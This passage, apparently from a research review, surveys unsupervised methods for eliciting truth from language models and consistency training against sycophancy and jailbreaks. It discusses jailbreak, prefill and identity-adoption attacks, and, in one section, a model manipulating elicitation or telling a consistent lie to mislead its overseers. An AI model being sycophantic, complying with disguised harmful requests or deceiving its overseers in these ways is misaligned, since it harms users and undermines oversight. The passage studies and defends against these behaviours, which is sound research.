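| Negative | Positive | 0.05, 0.95 | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Negative | Negative | 0.05, 0.95 | 0.05, 0.95 | 0.0025 |

In every row the two outputs sum to 1, so the consistency loss is 0, and the confidence loss is 0.05² = 0.0025. The probes disagree whenever Alice is wrong, but their losses are equal, so training favours neither. If the truth probe gave less confident outputs of 0.9 and 0.2, its loss would be 0.05, twenty times as high, and training would favour the probe that follows Alice.

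A second proof generalizes the point. If we replace any probe's outputs p⁺ and p⁻ on one question with 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, its answer flips but its loss stays the same. This requires a small correction to the original loss, which counted only outputs near 0 as confident. Flipping a perfect truth probe's answers to the right questions could therefore turn it into a probe for any set of answers, without changing its loss.

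The proofs show that such probes exist, but not that CCS will find them. A probe that takes a weighted sum of activations can compute only some properties, and training reaches some of those more easily than others. CCS can still find truth if truth is the *salient feature*, the one the model represents most strongly. But its success then depends on what is salient in that model and dataset, and the consistency condition does not ensure that it will succeed elsewhere.

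### The experiments of 2023

To see what CCS finds in practice, Farquhar and colleagues added distracting features to datasets Burns and colleagues had used. They tested three models that are now old, Chinchilla (70 billion parameters), T5-11B, and a version of T5 fine-tuned to follow instructions. For each setting, they trained 50 CCS probes that differed only in their random starting weights. They also tried two standard techniques that don't use consistency. *Principal component analysis* (PCA) finds the direction along which activations vary most, and *k-means* sorts activations into clusters.

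The crudest test added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt about a film review. With Chinchilla, accuracy at judging the reviews fell to chance (50%), and many of the CCS probes instead detected the added word with 100% accuracy. Real datasets are unlikely to contain anything like this, so the next prompts described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of each review. The unsupervised methods mostly predicted Alice's opinion. The instruction-tuned T5 showed this effect clearly only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

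In a subtler version of the experiment, the prompt did not include Alice's opinion on the question being asked. The task was to name the topic of a text, and in the worked examples Alice gave a wrong answer whenever the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes trained on Chinchilla predicted the wrong answer that Alice would give, while remaining accurate on other topics. Two other unsupervised methods, PCA and k-means, mostly predicted the correct answer.

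Throughout these experiments, a probe trained on true labels still worked well, so the models still represented the right answer, but the unsupervised methods picked something else. It is less clear what they picked. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe that seems to detect Alice's opinion may only be detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" appears twice in the prompt.

On TruthfulQA, even an ordinary change to the prompt, telling Chinchilla to interpret each question literally, made the unsupervised methods more accurate, especially PCA and k-means. Without labels, researchers could not have known which prompt to use. CCS and PCA also gave the same answers more often than two unrelated methods of equal accuracy would, which fits Schouten and Bloem's later finding that CCS depends more on how much activations vary than on consistency.

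### Features that are more salient than truth

ICM and bootstrapping later succeeded under favourable conditions. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, describe these conditions as idealised: the training sets had roughly as many true claims as false ones, no common feature was more salient than truth, and every question had a definite answer. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, removed each of these conditions in turn.

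They used Llama 3.1 base models and had them judge claims without reasoning step by step. The methods included CCS, PCA and bootstrapped prompting, which is related to ICM but takes less compute. They did not test ICM itself or any method that fine-tunes the model. They also tested *easy-to-hard generalisation*, which trains a probe on easy questions with known answers in the hope that it will work on harder ones. The easy questions here asked which of two numbers is larger.

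For the first test, the 8-billion-parameter model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a GSM8K maths problem. The researchers added a statement to the prompt that a professor had given a certain answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. When the researchers instead added exclamation marks and other punctuation to one solution, most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy, and when they changed its tense, most stayed within 2 points. The loss of accuracy therefore depends on the feature, since a professor's opinion, unlike a solution's tense, gives a model a ready guide to which answer people will accept.

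The professor was added artificially, but the same problem occurs in political data without any such addition. The LIAR dataset contains statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, with uncorrelated labels for whether each statement is correct and for its political stance. When the prompt asked about stance, every method's answers matched stance better than correctness, as they should. When the prompt asked whether the statements were factually correct, the answers still matched stance better for every method except ensembles of PCA probes.

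The result was similar for comments from news sites. Canavan and colleagues asked whether each comment was sexually explicit. With every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method except bootstrapped prompting, the answers matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better.

One possible explanation is that these methods find whichever feature is most salient. This is plausible but partly circular, because the main evidence that political stance is more salient than correctness is that the methods found political stance. To predict failures, researchers would need to measure salience separately, perhaps by how much the activations vary with each feature.

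### Rare cases and questions without an answer

Real uses of these methods may involve very few positive examples. For instance, if a company searches its AI agents' commands for malicious ones, most will be harmless. This should be a particular problem for CCS, because it subtracts the average activation of the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text's activation, and does the same for the "No" texts. If every claim in the training set is false, every "Yes" text is false and every "No" text is true. Subtracting the averages then removes the difference between true and false along with the difference between the words "Yes" and "No".

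The results only partly matched this reasoning. When the training set contained only incorrect maths solutions, CCS and PCA did at least as well as on a balanced set, which surprised the researchers. When it contained only correct solutions, both did significantly worse. Nobody has explained the asymmetry, and it shows how hard it is to predict from theory when these probes will work.

The more realistic test, Ctrl-Z, used sequences of ten computer commands. Some came from an AI agent doing a system administrator's task, and others from an agent told to download and run dummy malware while appearing to do the task. The score was the chance that a method ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

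When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, easy-to-hard generalisation scored 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model. No other method exceeded 0.75 on either model. On the 8-billion-parameter model, even the easy-to-hard probe scored only 0.67, although CCS had reached 0.75 with balanced data. Many scores were low even on balanced data. Canavan and colleagues attribute this partly to sequence length, another salient feature unrelated to safety.

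To test a method on questions without a definite answer, the researchers mixed maths solutions with political claims about how society should be run, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give correct solutions high scores, incorrect solutions low scores, and political claims scores in between. They measured this by the share of the total variance in scores that came from variation among the maths solutions. If the two groups have the same average score but the maths scores have a variance of 9 and the political scores a variance of 1, the share is 90%. If both have a variance of 9, the share is 50%, and the method is giving political claims scores as extreme as those it gives maths solutions.

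With the 70-billion-parameter model, some methods ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones more than 80% of the time, but every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method had a variance share below 60%. CCS had largely learned to separate maths from politics, a consistent distinction but not the intended one. Bootstrapped prompting labelled all the politically liberal answers as correct. A probe trained on true labels, with a target of 0.5 for political claims, did well. The activations therefore contained the information needed to express uncertainty, but the unsupervised methods did not use it.

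The bootstrapping result is a warning for anyone who wants to draw moral views out of a model without labels. Labelling every liberal answer as correct is a coherent pattern that a model trained on human text can easily recognise. The answers found by searching for coherence can therefore reflect one side's values in a political dispute, mislabelled as facts.

### Two partial remedies and silent failure

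Canavan and colleagues tried two ways to make the methods more robust. One was to combine unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods, for example by training a probe to minimise both the CCS loss on hard questions and the error on easy labelled ones. The easy labels might exclude irrelevant features, while the hard questions keep the probe relevant to the task.

The other idea was to combine many probes, in the hope that some of them track truth. The researchers used up to 256 probes, with directions that were either random or found by PCA. One version added the probes one at a time, reversing any that disagreed with the group on at least half of the examples. Another combined both ideas by giving more weight to probes that did well on the easy questions.

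Each idea helped in some cases, but neither was reliable. Ensembles of PCA probes avoided following political stance on LIAR but still followed toxicity in the news comments. An earlier proposal, which sorts activations into clusters and normalises each separately, made no appreciable difference to the problem with the professor's opinion.

Researchers noticed all these failures only because they had the true labels, which people who need unsupervised elicitation lack. For example, a company might use it to check whether its AI systems were breaking the law in ways that no human would notice. It would have no labels for those cases, so the method could fail without warning until the consequences became obvious. Canavan and colleagues call this *silent failure*. The CCS loss would not reveal it, because a probe for the wrong feature can have as low a loss as a probe for truth.

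They recommend evaluating new methods on datasets with the difficulties that real uses will have. They warn that even success on their own datasets would not be enough, because real tasks could have difficulties that nobody anticipated. Standard machine learning has the same problem whenever conditions change after testing, but its users can usually collect some new labels and check.

### A theory of why coherence often works

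These failures make it more puzzling that unsupervised methods did so well on ordinary benchmarks. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* offers an explanation. It defines the coherence of a set of answers a₁, …, aₙ as

log₂ p(a₁) + log₂ p(a₂ | a₁) + … + log₂ p(aₙ | a₁, …, aₙ₋₁) = log₂ p(a₁, …, aₙ).

Coherence is thus the logarithm of the *joint likelihood*, the probability that the model assigns to all the answers together. ICM's mutual predictability is similar, but it conditions each answer on all the others instead of only the earlier ones.

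An example from the paper shows how choosing the most coherent answer differs from answering questions one by one. A model must predict which sauces a person uses on burgers and on fries. It assigns a probability of 0.3 to mayonnaise on both and splits the remaining 0.7 equally among four other pairs, which combine mustard or some other sauce on the burger with ketchup or some other sauce on the fries. Each of these pairs gets 0.175. For either food alone, mayonnaise is the least likely answer, at 0.3 against 0.35 for each alternative. But mayonnaise on both is the most likely pair, so it is the most coherent answer.

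The most coherent answers are also the ones with the shortest description in an efficient code. Such a code gives short descriptions to likely outcomes and long ones to unlikely outcomes, using about log₂(1/p) bits for an outcome of probability p. In a code based on this model, mayonnaise on both takes 1.74 bits, and any other pair takes 2.51.

Coherence is connected to *regularisation*, the standard remedy for rules that fit a small set of examples by accident. Many rules may fit the labelled examples but disagree on others, and a penalty on description length favours the simpler rules. Here, a rule is simple if it can be described briefly using the pretrained model's representations. For example, "label correct arithmetic True" can be a short rule because the model already represents arithmetic.

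The paper's main theorem concerns learners who have some labelled questions and many unlabelled ones, and who choose answers by balancing accuracy on the labelled questions against description length. Let D be the distribution from which the true labels come, and P the distribution used for the code. The theorem gives a lower bound on accuracy that is highest when P minimises the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*

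KL(D ‖ P) = Σ D(π) log₂ [D(π) / P(π)],

where the sum covers every complete set of answers π. This is the average number of extra bits needed to describe labels from D with a code designed for P. The best code therefore comes from the model that most closely matches the source of the true labels, and for most purposes a pretrained model is the closest match available.

### What the theorem does not guarantee

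Whether the most coherent answers are true depends on that match. Suppose the person in the sauce example always uses mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries. The divergence is then log₂(1/0.175) = 2.51 bits, and choosing the most coherent pair gets both answers wrong. The theorem identifies the best P for this type of learning, but the best available P may still be poor. On questions that most people get wrong, a model that has learned to predict human text may give the wrong answers a higher joint likelihood than the true ones.

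The result also establishes optimality only in a narrow sense. It compares only methods that penalise description length, and it ranks them by their guaranteed minimum accuracy, not the accuracy they actually reach. The proof also assumes a demand for near-certainty so strict that, as the paper acknowledges, the assumption may not hold in practice. Under that assumption, the guaranteed minimum is above zero only if there are far more labelled examples than bits needed to describe the answers.

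ICM uses no labelled examples of the task. To cover such methods, the paper treats the model's earlier training as a source of labelled examples, and conjectures that maximising coherence alone is then equivalent to balancing accuracy and description length. It supports the conjecture with only an informal argument. The theory also assumes that the order of the answers does not affect their joint likelihood, which is only approximately true of language models.

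By the paper's own account, the loss of accuracy has no limit when the unlabelled questions have little or nothing in common with the labelled ones. Unfortunately, that is true of questions far beyond what people can check, where unsupervised elicitation would be most valuable.

Its experiments give the theory mixed support. In one, a small Llama model repeatedly revised its answers to 100 maths questions, each time using its other answers as examples. Its average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. However, each run typically peaked about halfway through, at an average of 45.9%, and further revision tended to undo part of the gain.

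A second experiment is more encouraging. For groups of about five related problems in applied mathematics, GPT-5 wrote honest solutions and deliberately wrong but convincing ones. A model with only 0.6 billion parameters, far too weak to check the mathematics, then scored them. It rated the deceptive solutions as more probable than the honest ones when it scored each solution alone. But the honest solutions raised one another's probability more than the deceptive ones did, and a score based on this increase distinguished the two kinds much better. The paper suggests that anyone arguing for something false must avoid truths that would expose it, and that this avoidance shows when related arguments are compared. It is unknown whether the method would also work on a model that had learned to deceive in training, rather than one instructed to write wrong solutions.

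The paper addresses the worry that coherence will lead to a conspiracy theory or some other consistent falsehood. It argues that most such falsehoods contradict much of what the model learned in training, so they have low joint likelihood. This is a good reason to expect coherence to reject the claim that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon, but a much weaker one in the cases that Canavan and colleagues tested, because sorting statements by political stance or agreeing with a professor contradicts nothing in the training data. The paper leaves open whether the model's knowledge is enough to single out one best set of answers.

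### Does predictability solve the problem?

Wen and colleagues accept the criticism of CCS and present mutual predictability as ICM's answer to it. When the logical rules allow several labellings, as they did for Arnel's pencils, mutual predictability also requires the labels to follow a concept that the model recognises.

Requiring labels to be predictable from one another excludes many arbitrary solutions. A random division of questions into two groups satisfies the CCS conditions, but no model could predict one label from the others. But predictability favours any pattern the model recognises, and the professor's opinion is one such pattern. Bootstrapped prompting uses the model's predictions in much the same way, and the professor's opinion and political stance misled it. Nobody has published a test of ICM on these datasets, so it might do better, but nothing in its objective favours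 truth over another familiar concept.

ICM can also fail for the opposite reason, when the concept people want is not salient to the model, as with the invented preference for poems that mention the sun. Coherence can therefore identify truth only if the model represents truth more strongly than competing concepts. ICM's accuracy on school mathematics suggests that this condition holds there, but is no evidence that it holds for disputed history or new science.

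### Adding more consistency conditions

CCS checks only that a statement and its negation get opposite answers. A stricter method could also require the same answer under different wordings, or check that "A and B" is never more probable than A. This would rule out some false solutions. For example, if the same film review appeared once with "Banana" added and once with "Shed" added, a probe that tracks the added word would give two different answers and fail the wording check.

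Farquhar and colleagues expect more consistency rules to remove only the easy cases. Language models predict text by many kinds of people, so it helps them to represent what those people believe. Someone who believes a claim will usually reject its negation and accept paraphrases of it, so the added rules would not eliminate features such as "Alice believes this". Burns has suggested that there might be so few truth-like features that researchers could list them all and identify the model's own beliefs among them. Farquhar and colleagues doubt there are so few, since a model could usefully represent many superstitions and the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people.

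Their argument is strongest for a carefully worked-out belief system. Most people are less consistent, and a common misconception often conflicts with other things the same people accept. Enough consistency conditions linking different subjects might expose these conflicts, and the true answers might fit together better than the popular ones. But they would not rule out a well-organised ideology or the views of experts who share a mistake. The reply is also untested. Canavan and colleagues list more sophisticated consistency conditions among the ideas they did not study.

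Researchers could also target a known distraction directly by requiring the same answer with and without a professor's opinion in the prompt. That would rule out a probe or a set of labels that depends on that opinion. But this works only for distractions that researchers have thought of, and they can't remove a statement's political stance without changing the statement.

### A model that interferes

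In the cases so far, the method has found the wrong feature without any interference from the model. A model trying to mislead its overseers could make matters worse. ICM and bootstrapping depend on the probabilities the model gives to labels, so a model able to recognise the procedure might make a false set of labels look more predictable than the true set. CCS reads activations instead, which may be harder for a model to control, but nobody has shown that they are safe from manipulation. Canavan and colleagues did not test any of this.

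Using a base model probably lowers the risk, since it has had no further training that could give it lasting aims of its own, but the underlying difficulty remains. In the discussion of Wen and colleagues' post, a researcher supervising follow-up work said that his enthusiasm for the method would depend on cases where an AI knows very well what people want to hear but believes something else. In such cases, what people want to hear is salient and largely consistent, so an unsupervised method could select it even if the model were not trying to deceive anyone.

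*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* argues, more optimistically, that comparing many of a model's answers should expose deception, because a lie that seems plausible in one conversation will conflict with what the model says in others. This should work against a model that lies carelessly or only occasionally. It would fail against a model that told the same false story in every context and adjusted its other answers to fit, because those answers would not contradict each other.

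## Training a model to give consistent answers

*Consistency training* changes a model by rewarding it for agreeing with its own answers to related prompts. CCS leaves the model unchanged, and ICM only produces labels, which researchers may use for training. Mistakes are more serious in consistency training because a bad training target alters the model that people will use, whereas researchers can discard a probe that tracks the wrong feature.

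*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) argues that some alignment problems are better seen as failures of consistency than as a lack of correct answers. A sycophantic model may answer a factual question correctly, then change its answer once the user states an opinion. A model may also refuse a harmful request but comply when a *jailbreak* prompt disguises it, for instance as part of a story. In both cases the model already responds well to the plain prompt, so its developers can train it to respond the same way to the altered prompt instead of writing a better answer.

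The argument doesn't apply when the model answers a plainly worded question wrongly or grants a plainly worded harmful request. For their jailbreak experiments, Irpan and colleagues therefore kept only requests that the model refused when they were worded plainly but granted when they were disguised. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, found that consistency training can strengthen a model's existing faults.

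### Matching answers

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced the simplest method, Bias-augmented Consistency Training (BCT). With a sum from Irpan and colleagues' paper, it works like this:

1. Start with a clean prompt: "What is 2 + 2? (A) 5, (B) 4."
2. Record the model's own reply, such as "2 + 2 is 4, so the answer is (B)."
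3. Add a misleading cue to make a *wrapped* prompt, for instance by having the user express a preference for (A) before asking the same question.
4. Fine-tune the model to give the reply from step 2 to the prompt from step 3.

If y is the recorded reply, training minimises −log pθ(y | wrapped prompt). If the cue lowers the reply's probability to 0.2, the loss is −log 0.2 = 1.61, and it falls to 0.11 if training raises the probability to 0.9. The procedure never checks whether the reply is correct, so if the model had chosen (A) in step 2, it would have learned to answer 5 whatever the user suggested.

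Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on prompts in which a user suggested an answer. The suggestions were chosen at random, so some were correct and the model could not succeed by always avoiding them. The researchers then measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when a cue pointed to it. On new tasks, this difference fell from 23% to 3%, but only to 16% in a control model trained on its own answers to prompts without cues.

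BCT also reduced the average effect of eight kinds of cue that were absent from training from 43% to 27%, compared with 38% for the control. The gains were uneven. When a user asked "Are you sure?", the model abandoned a correct answer 17% of the time, down from 50%, but the effect of an argument for a wrong option fell only from 67% to 59%. BCT barely changed how often the model switched its preference between two texts when their order changed, perhaps because the prompt contained no cue that the model could learn to ignore.

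### Matching activations

Irpan and colleagues' own method, Activation Consistency Training (ACT), uses the same pairs of prompts but no replies. The model processes the clean prompt, and the researchers record the activations that each layer passes to the next. They then train the model to produce similar activations on the wrapped prompt. The loss is the average, over layers and tokens, of

‖h(wrapped) − h₀(clean)‖²,

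where h is the list of activations in the model under training and h₀ is the list in the original model. The double bars and the square mean that the differences between matching entries are squared and added up. If a list had only three entries, with values (1, 0, 2) for the clean prompt and (1, 2, 1) for the wrapped one, the distance would be 0² + 2² + 1² = 5.

The comparison covers only the matching tokens at the end of the two prompts. In the example, these make up the whole question, because the cue comes before it. Training on all token positions had made the model's behaviour unstable.

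Before building ACT, the researchers tested the idea without training. They copied activations from the clean prompt into Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, as it processed the wrapped prompt. The model then avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. Copying a single layer gave only 65%, so ACT applies to every layer.

### Why the targets should be fresh

In both methods, the target comes from the model about to be trained. Many developers instead reuse a fixed set of approved answers, which can go out of date. If the developers change their guidelines, training on the old answers still teaches the old policy. If a weaker model wrote the answers, training on them can make a stronger model worse.

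To test the second problem, Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to resist sycophancy using answers written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. The rate at which it resisted wrong suggestions fell from 86.0% to 81.4%, and it did much worse on general knowledge. The jailbreak results were mixed. A model trained on responses from Gemini 2.0 Flash, one generation older, blocked fewer attacks than one trained with BCT but answered harmless requests more often. The researchers suggest that the older model may not have been weak enough to do damage.

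### Sycophancy and jailbreak results

The table gives Irpan and colleagues' main results. The sycophancy columns show how often each model avoided the user's wrong suggestion, so higher is better. The jailbreak columns show how often attacks from the ClearHarm dataset succeeded, so lower is better.

| Model | Sycophancy avoided: before | ACT | BCT | Jailbreak success: before | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
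| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 64.0% | 61.7% | 54.4% | 16.9% | 2.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 82.4% | 80.0% | 71.3% | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 73.3% | 74.0% | 88.8% | 72.4% | 33.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 80.1% | 79.5% | 76.4% | 56.3% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% | 67.8% | 52.2% | 2.9% |

The two methods reduced sycophancy about equally on the Gemma models. On Gemini, which was already fairly resistant, BCT helped a little and ACT's gain was within the margin of error. BCT did better than ACT on jailbreaks for every model.

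BCT protected Gemini but also made it refuse more harmless requests. Gemini originally answered 98% of a set of harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks. It answered 73% after BCT and 95% after ACT. The set had only 105 requests, and the researchers left out the examples of harmless requests that developers normally add to prevent such refusals.

BCT does not always carry over to new cues. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained two models on one kind of cue and tested them on five others. The average effect of the new cues fell for Llama 3.1 8B but not for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which became more susceptible to the only cue that spanned several turns. They also found that BCT can teach a model to stop mentioning a cue it still follows.

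### Training on the model's own mistakes

BCT trains a model on text that it wrote without the cue, so the model gets no practice at correcting what it would write with the cue present. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, address this with on-policy consistency training (OPCT), which uses two copies of the model. The *student* reads the wrapped prompt and writes a reply. The *teacher*, a frozen copy of the original model, reads the clean prompt and assigns a probability to each token of the student's reply. Training lowers the average of

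log(student's probability) − log(teacher's probability).

Suppose the student, given the cue, chooses (A) with probability 0.8 and (B) with probability 0.2, while the teacher, without the cue, gives them 0.05 and 0.95. The difference in log probability is log(0.8/0.05) = 2.77 for (A) and log(0.2/0.95) = −1.56 for (B). The average, weighted by how often the student chooses each answer, is 0.8 × 2.77 − 0.2 × 1.56, or about 1.9. It is zero only when the student's probabilities with the cue match the teacher's without it. The replies the student trains on change as the student changes.

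Across three models, OPCT lowered the rate at which they chose the user's wrong answer from 15.4% to 8.1%, while BCT lowered it to 11.2%. After OPCT, adding the cue raised the rate by only 1 to 3 percentage points, so most of the remaining 8.1% was probably ordinary error.

Both methods blocked nearly all of a fixed set of jailbreaks. Han and colleagues then trained a separate model to attack each defended one. These attacks succeeded on about 12% of harmful requests to Qwen3-4B after BCT, but on none after OPCT. For Qwen3-8B, the rates were 4% after BCT and 1% after OPCT. The two methods were about equal for gpt-oss-20b. The size of OPCT's advantage is uncertain because the average share of attacks that BCT resisted is 87% in the paper's abstract but about 95% in its results section.

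The teacher can also receive information that the student does not. In one test, the teacher's prompt included the safety fact that children under two should not eat whole cherry tomatoes, while the student saw only a request for a snack recipe with whole cherry tomatoes for a 20-month-old. Training on such pairs taught models to warn about hazards without a reminder, even in safety domains not covered in training. OPCT did better than training on fixed answers for two of the three models and matched it for the third, although one model also became more likely to refuse harmless requests.

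OPCT cannot teach a behaviour unless some prompt elicits it from the teacher. It also needs more computation than BCT. Han and colleagues compared it only with other forms of consistency training.

### Other internal targets and new threats

ACT matches the activations that pass between layers, but training can also match what happens inside a layer. Each layer has an attention component, which lets a token draw on information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which then processes each token separately. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) introduced AttCT, which matches attention patterns, and MLPCT, which matches activations inside the MLPs. On sycophancy, averaged over five models, AttCT removed about 98% of the effect of new cues and MLPCT about 81%. Both did substantially better than BCT.

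The study also tested the methods on new threats. In one, the prompt contains facts about a person that are harmless individually but together lead the model to take on that person's identity. With 32 facts about a harmful figure such as Stalin or Voldemort, a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters claimed to be that figure 93% of the time. The average safety score of its answers to two moral questions fell from 100 to 11. BCT stopped this completely for all 44 figures tested, although the training data covered only Hitler.

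MLPCT also stopped the model from adopting any identity, but it lowered the safety score for benign figures such as Marie Curie and Mozart from 90 to 60. The score was exactly 60 for each of the 20 figures, which suggests that the model had settled on one stock reply. BCT kept these scores high, but it also stopped the model from adopting benign identities, which it had previously done 97% of the time. Users who want to talk to "Einstein" might consider that a loss.

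Another threat is the *prefill attack*, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply, such as "Yes, absolutely". BCT reduced the success of these attacks to zero. ACT, AttCT and MLPCT are unsuited to the problem because a token's activations don't depend on later tokens. Words added after the prompt leave the prompt's activations unchanged, so these methods have no difference to remove. In another test, a user rejected a Gemma model's answers for 20 turns, and the model's replies grew increasingly distressed. BCT almost eliminated the distress, while the other three methods made it worse.

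In a summary of the study, Gautam, Shah and colleagues recommend internal methods when each token that matters in the wrapped prompt has a counterpart in the clean prompt, and BCT when the problem develops over the whole reply. No method stopped every attack. All of them failed on one standard sycophancy benchmark and on prompts that gave the facts about a person after the question.

Training against one threat sometimes affected another. On Gemma 3 27B, BCT against jailbreaks cut the effect of sycophantic cues by 58%. But BCT against frustration raised the success rate of ClearHarm requests from 49% to 87%, perhaps because the model had learned to stay calm and keep helping. BCT against jailbreaks didn't lower that rate, which went from 49% to 51%, whereas Irpan and colleagues had reduced the rate they measured on the same model from 76% to 11%. The two teams used different training data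 and judges, so BCT's success against jailbreaks seems to depend on such details.

### Training for logical consistency

BCT and its relatives mostly teach a model that certain text should make no difference. Logical consistency requires more, because a model that accepts a claim should also accept what follows from it. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, trained Llama-2-7B, now an old model, to do this. Their method starts with a *seed* statement, which can come from the model or from a trusted source:

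1. The model writes some statements that follow from the seed and some that contradict it.
2. The model gives a probability that each statement, including the seed, is true.
3. The researchers choose the most probable set of true and false labels that fits together. If the seed is true, everything that follows from it must be true and everything that contradicts it must be false.
4. They fine-tune the model on the statements labelled true.

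Suppose the seed is "Meiji was the last emperor of Japan" and the model gives it a probability of 0.6. It gives 0.1 to an implication, "Japan has had no emperor since Meiji", and 0.95 to a contradiction, "Hirohito became emperor after Meiji". If the seed is true, the implication must be true and the contradiction false, and this labelling has a probability of 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.003. If the seed is false, the most probable labelling makes the implication false and the contradiction true, with a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.342. The method therefore labels the seed false, although the model gave it a probability of 0.6 when judging it alone.

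When the model wrote the seeds itself, its accuracy at judging factual claims rose from 71.7% to 83.5%. The researchers also used pairs of conflicting claims, such as one that the actress Zendaya grew up in the United States and another that she grew up in Scotland. Before training, the model called both claims true in 34.4% of pairs, and training lowered this to 19.2%.

The logical step may account for little of that drop. Training only on seeds the model already rated probable lowered the figure to 20.4%. A version that generated contradictions but no implications lowered it to 12.0%, but left the model no more accurate than the full method did.

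### Passing a new fact on to its consequences

Logical training can also help developers update a model. In the paper's example, a model that learns that Rishi Sunak has replaced Boris Johnson as Britain's prime minister should also change its answer about who is married to the prime minister. Ordinary fine-tuning on the new fact rarely achieves this. After learning ten invented facts that way, Llama-2-7B correctly answered only 0.7% of questions that required combining one of them with other knowledge.

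Akyürek and colleagues treated the new fact as true, had the model recall related facts and draw conclusions, and trained it on the resulting questions and answers. Accuracy rose to between 30% and 42%. With 1,000 new facts at once, accuracy was only 15.4%, compared with 4.1% for ordinary fine-tuning. They also tested reversals, such as learning who a celebrity's mother is and then naming the mother's child. Accuracy rose from 2.2% to 48.3% for parents and children, but stayed below 16% for people and their descriptions. They warn that the same method could make a model better at producing consistent falsehoods.

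Later methods spread changes to related claims more directly. In *ChainEdit*, Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025) use logical rules from databases of facts to find linked claims and edit them together, which improved performance on logical consequences by more than 30% over earlier methods. How well an edit spreads also depends on how the model stores facts. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) describes models trained from scratch on artificial networks of relations. Only those that developed a particular mathematical structure for relations could infer reversed facts and carry an edit through to related ones. Better editing methods alone may therefore not fix inconsistent updates.

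Other work targets different kinds of consistency. In *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues had models answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly while seeing their earlier answers. Their answer probabilities drifted at first and then settled. Fine-tuning with a loss for self-consistency reduced the early drift without lowering accuracy. *Self-CTRL* (2026) rewards a model when its behaviour matches the rules it states. If a model states that it would refuse a request but then complies, it can earn the reward either by refusing or by stating a looser rule.

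Capable models still have room to improve. Gu and Chen found that GPT-5.4 answered every version of a question correctly for only half of their nested-negation questions. They leave open whether consistency training could fix these failures without making the model less accurate.

### More consistent beliefs or more uniform answers?

Consistent answers are weak evidence of consistent beliefs, because software can make a model's answers consistent without changing the model. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) describes a program that compares a model's answers to a claim and its negation and makes them logically consistent, leaving the model's weights unchanged.

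Training could likewise change a model's outputs more than its representations. When Irpan and colleagues applied BCT to Gemma 3 4B, its answers to clean and wrapped prompts became more alike, but its activations on them moved further apart. This doesn't prove that the model's beliefs still differed between the two kinds of prompt, because activations also represent much else, including what the user wants. ACT did bring the activations closer together, but this doesn't prove that the beliefs agreed, because ACT directly trains the model to reduce that distance.

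The best evidence that BCT does more than teach set answers comes from Chua and colleagues' experiments, where training on short answers alone also reduced the influence of new cues by 30% when the model reasoned step by step. But a general habit of ignoring users' opinions would explain this just as well as firmer beliefs would. Irpan and colleagues' cues always favoured a wrong answer, so even a model that habitually avoided the user's choice would have scored well. Their jailbreak results are even weaker evidence about belief, because a refusal doesn't show what a model takes to be true.

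Deductive closure training seems closer to changing beliefs, since its tests cover the consequences of a fact. But the model may have generated those consequences during training and only needed to recall them.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, offer better tests. They gave Llama 3.3 70B false facts, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, and asked three questions:

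- Does the model use the claim in related tasks, such as programming a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance costs?
- Does it keep the claim under pressure, for instance when another model argues against it?
- Do its activations for the claim resemble those for true statements?

Models given the false fact in a system prompt passed the first test but often abandoned the claim when challenged. Models fine-tuned on many varied documents that treated the fact as true usually passed all three tests, unless the claim was absurd. One model trained to accept a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The probe results were also hard to interpret, because a stricter kind of probe could tell most of the implanted facts from true ones but may have detected the style of the training documents rather than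 disbelief.

The same tests would suit a model after consistency training. In one of Chua and colleagues' examples, GPT-3.5 reasoned that oil spills reduce the nutrients available to plants, then argued the opposite when the prompt favoured another answer. If BCT gave the model a firmer belief that oil spills reduce these nutrients, it should also rely on that belief when advising a farmer who hints at the opposite view. A probe trained on unrelated facts should classify the claim as true with and without the hint.

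The model should also change its mind when a user gives it a good reason, such as soil measurements that show more nutrients after a particular spill. A model that had only learned to ignore users would not do this. The main sycophancy tests of BCT, ACT and OPCT cannot detect that failure, because the user in them is always wrong.

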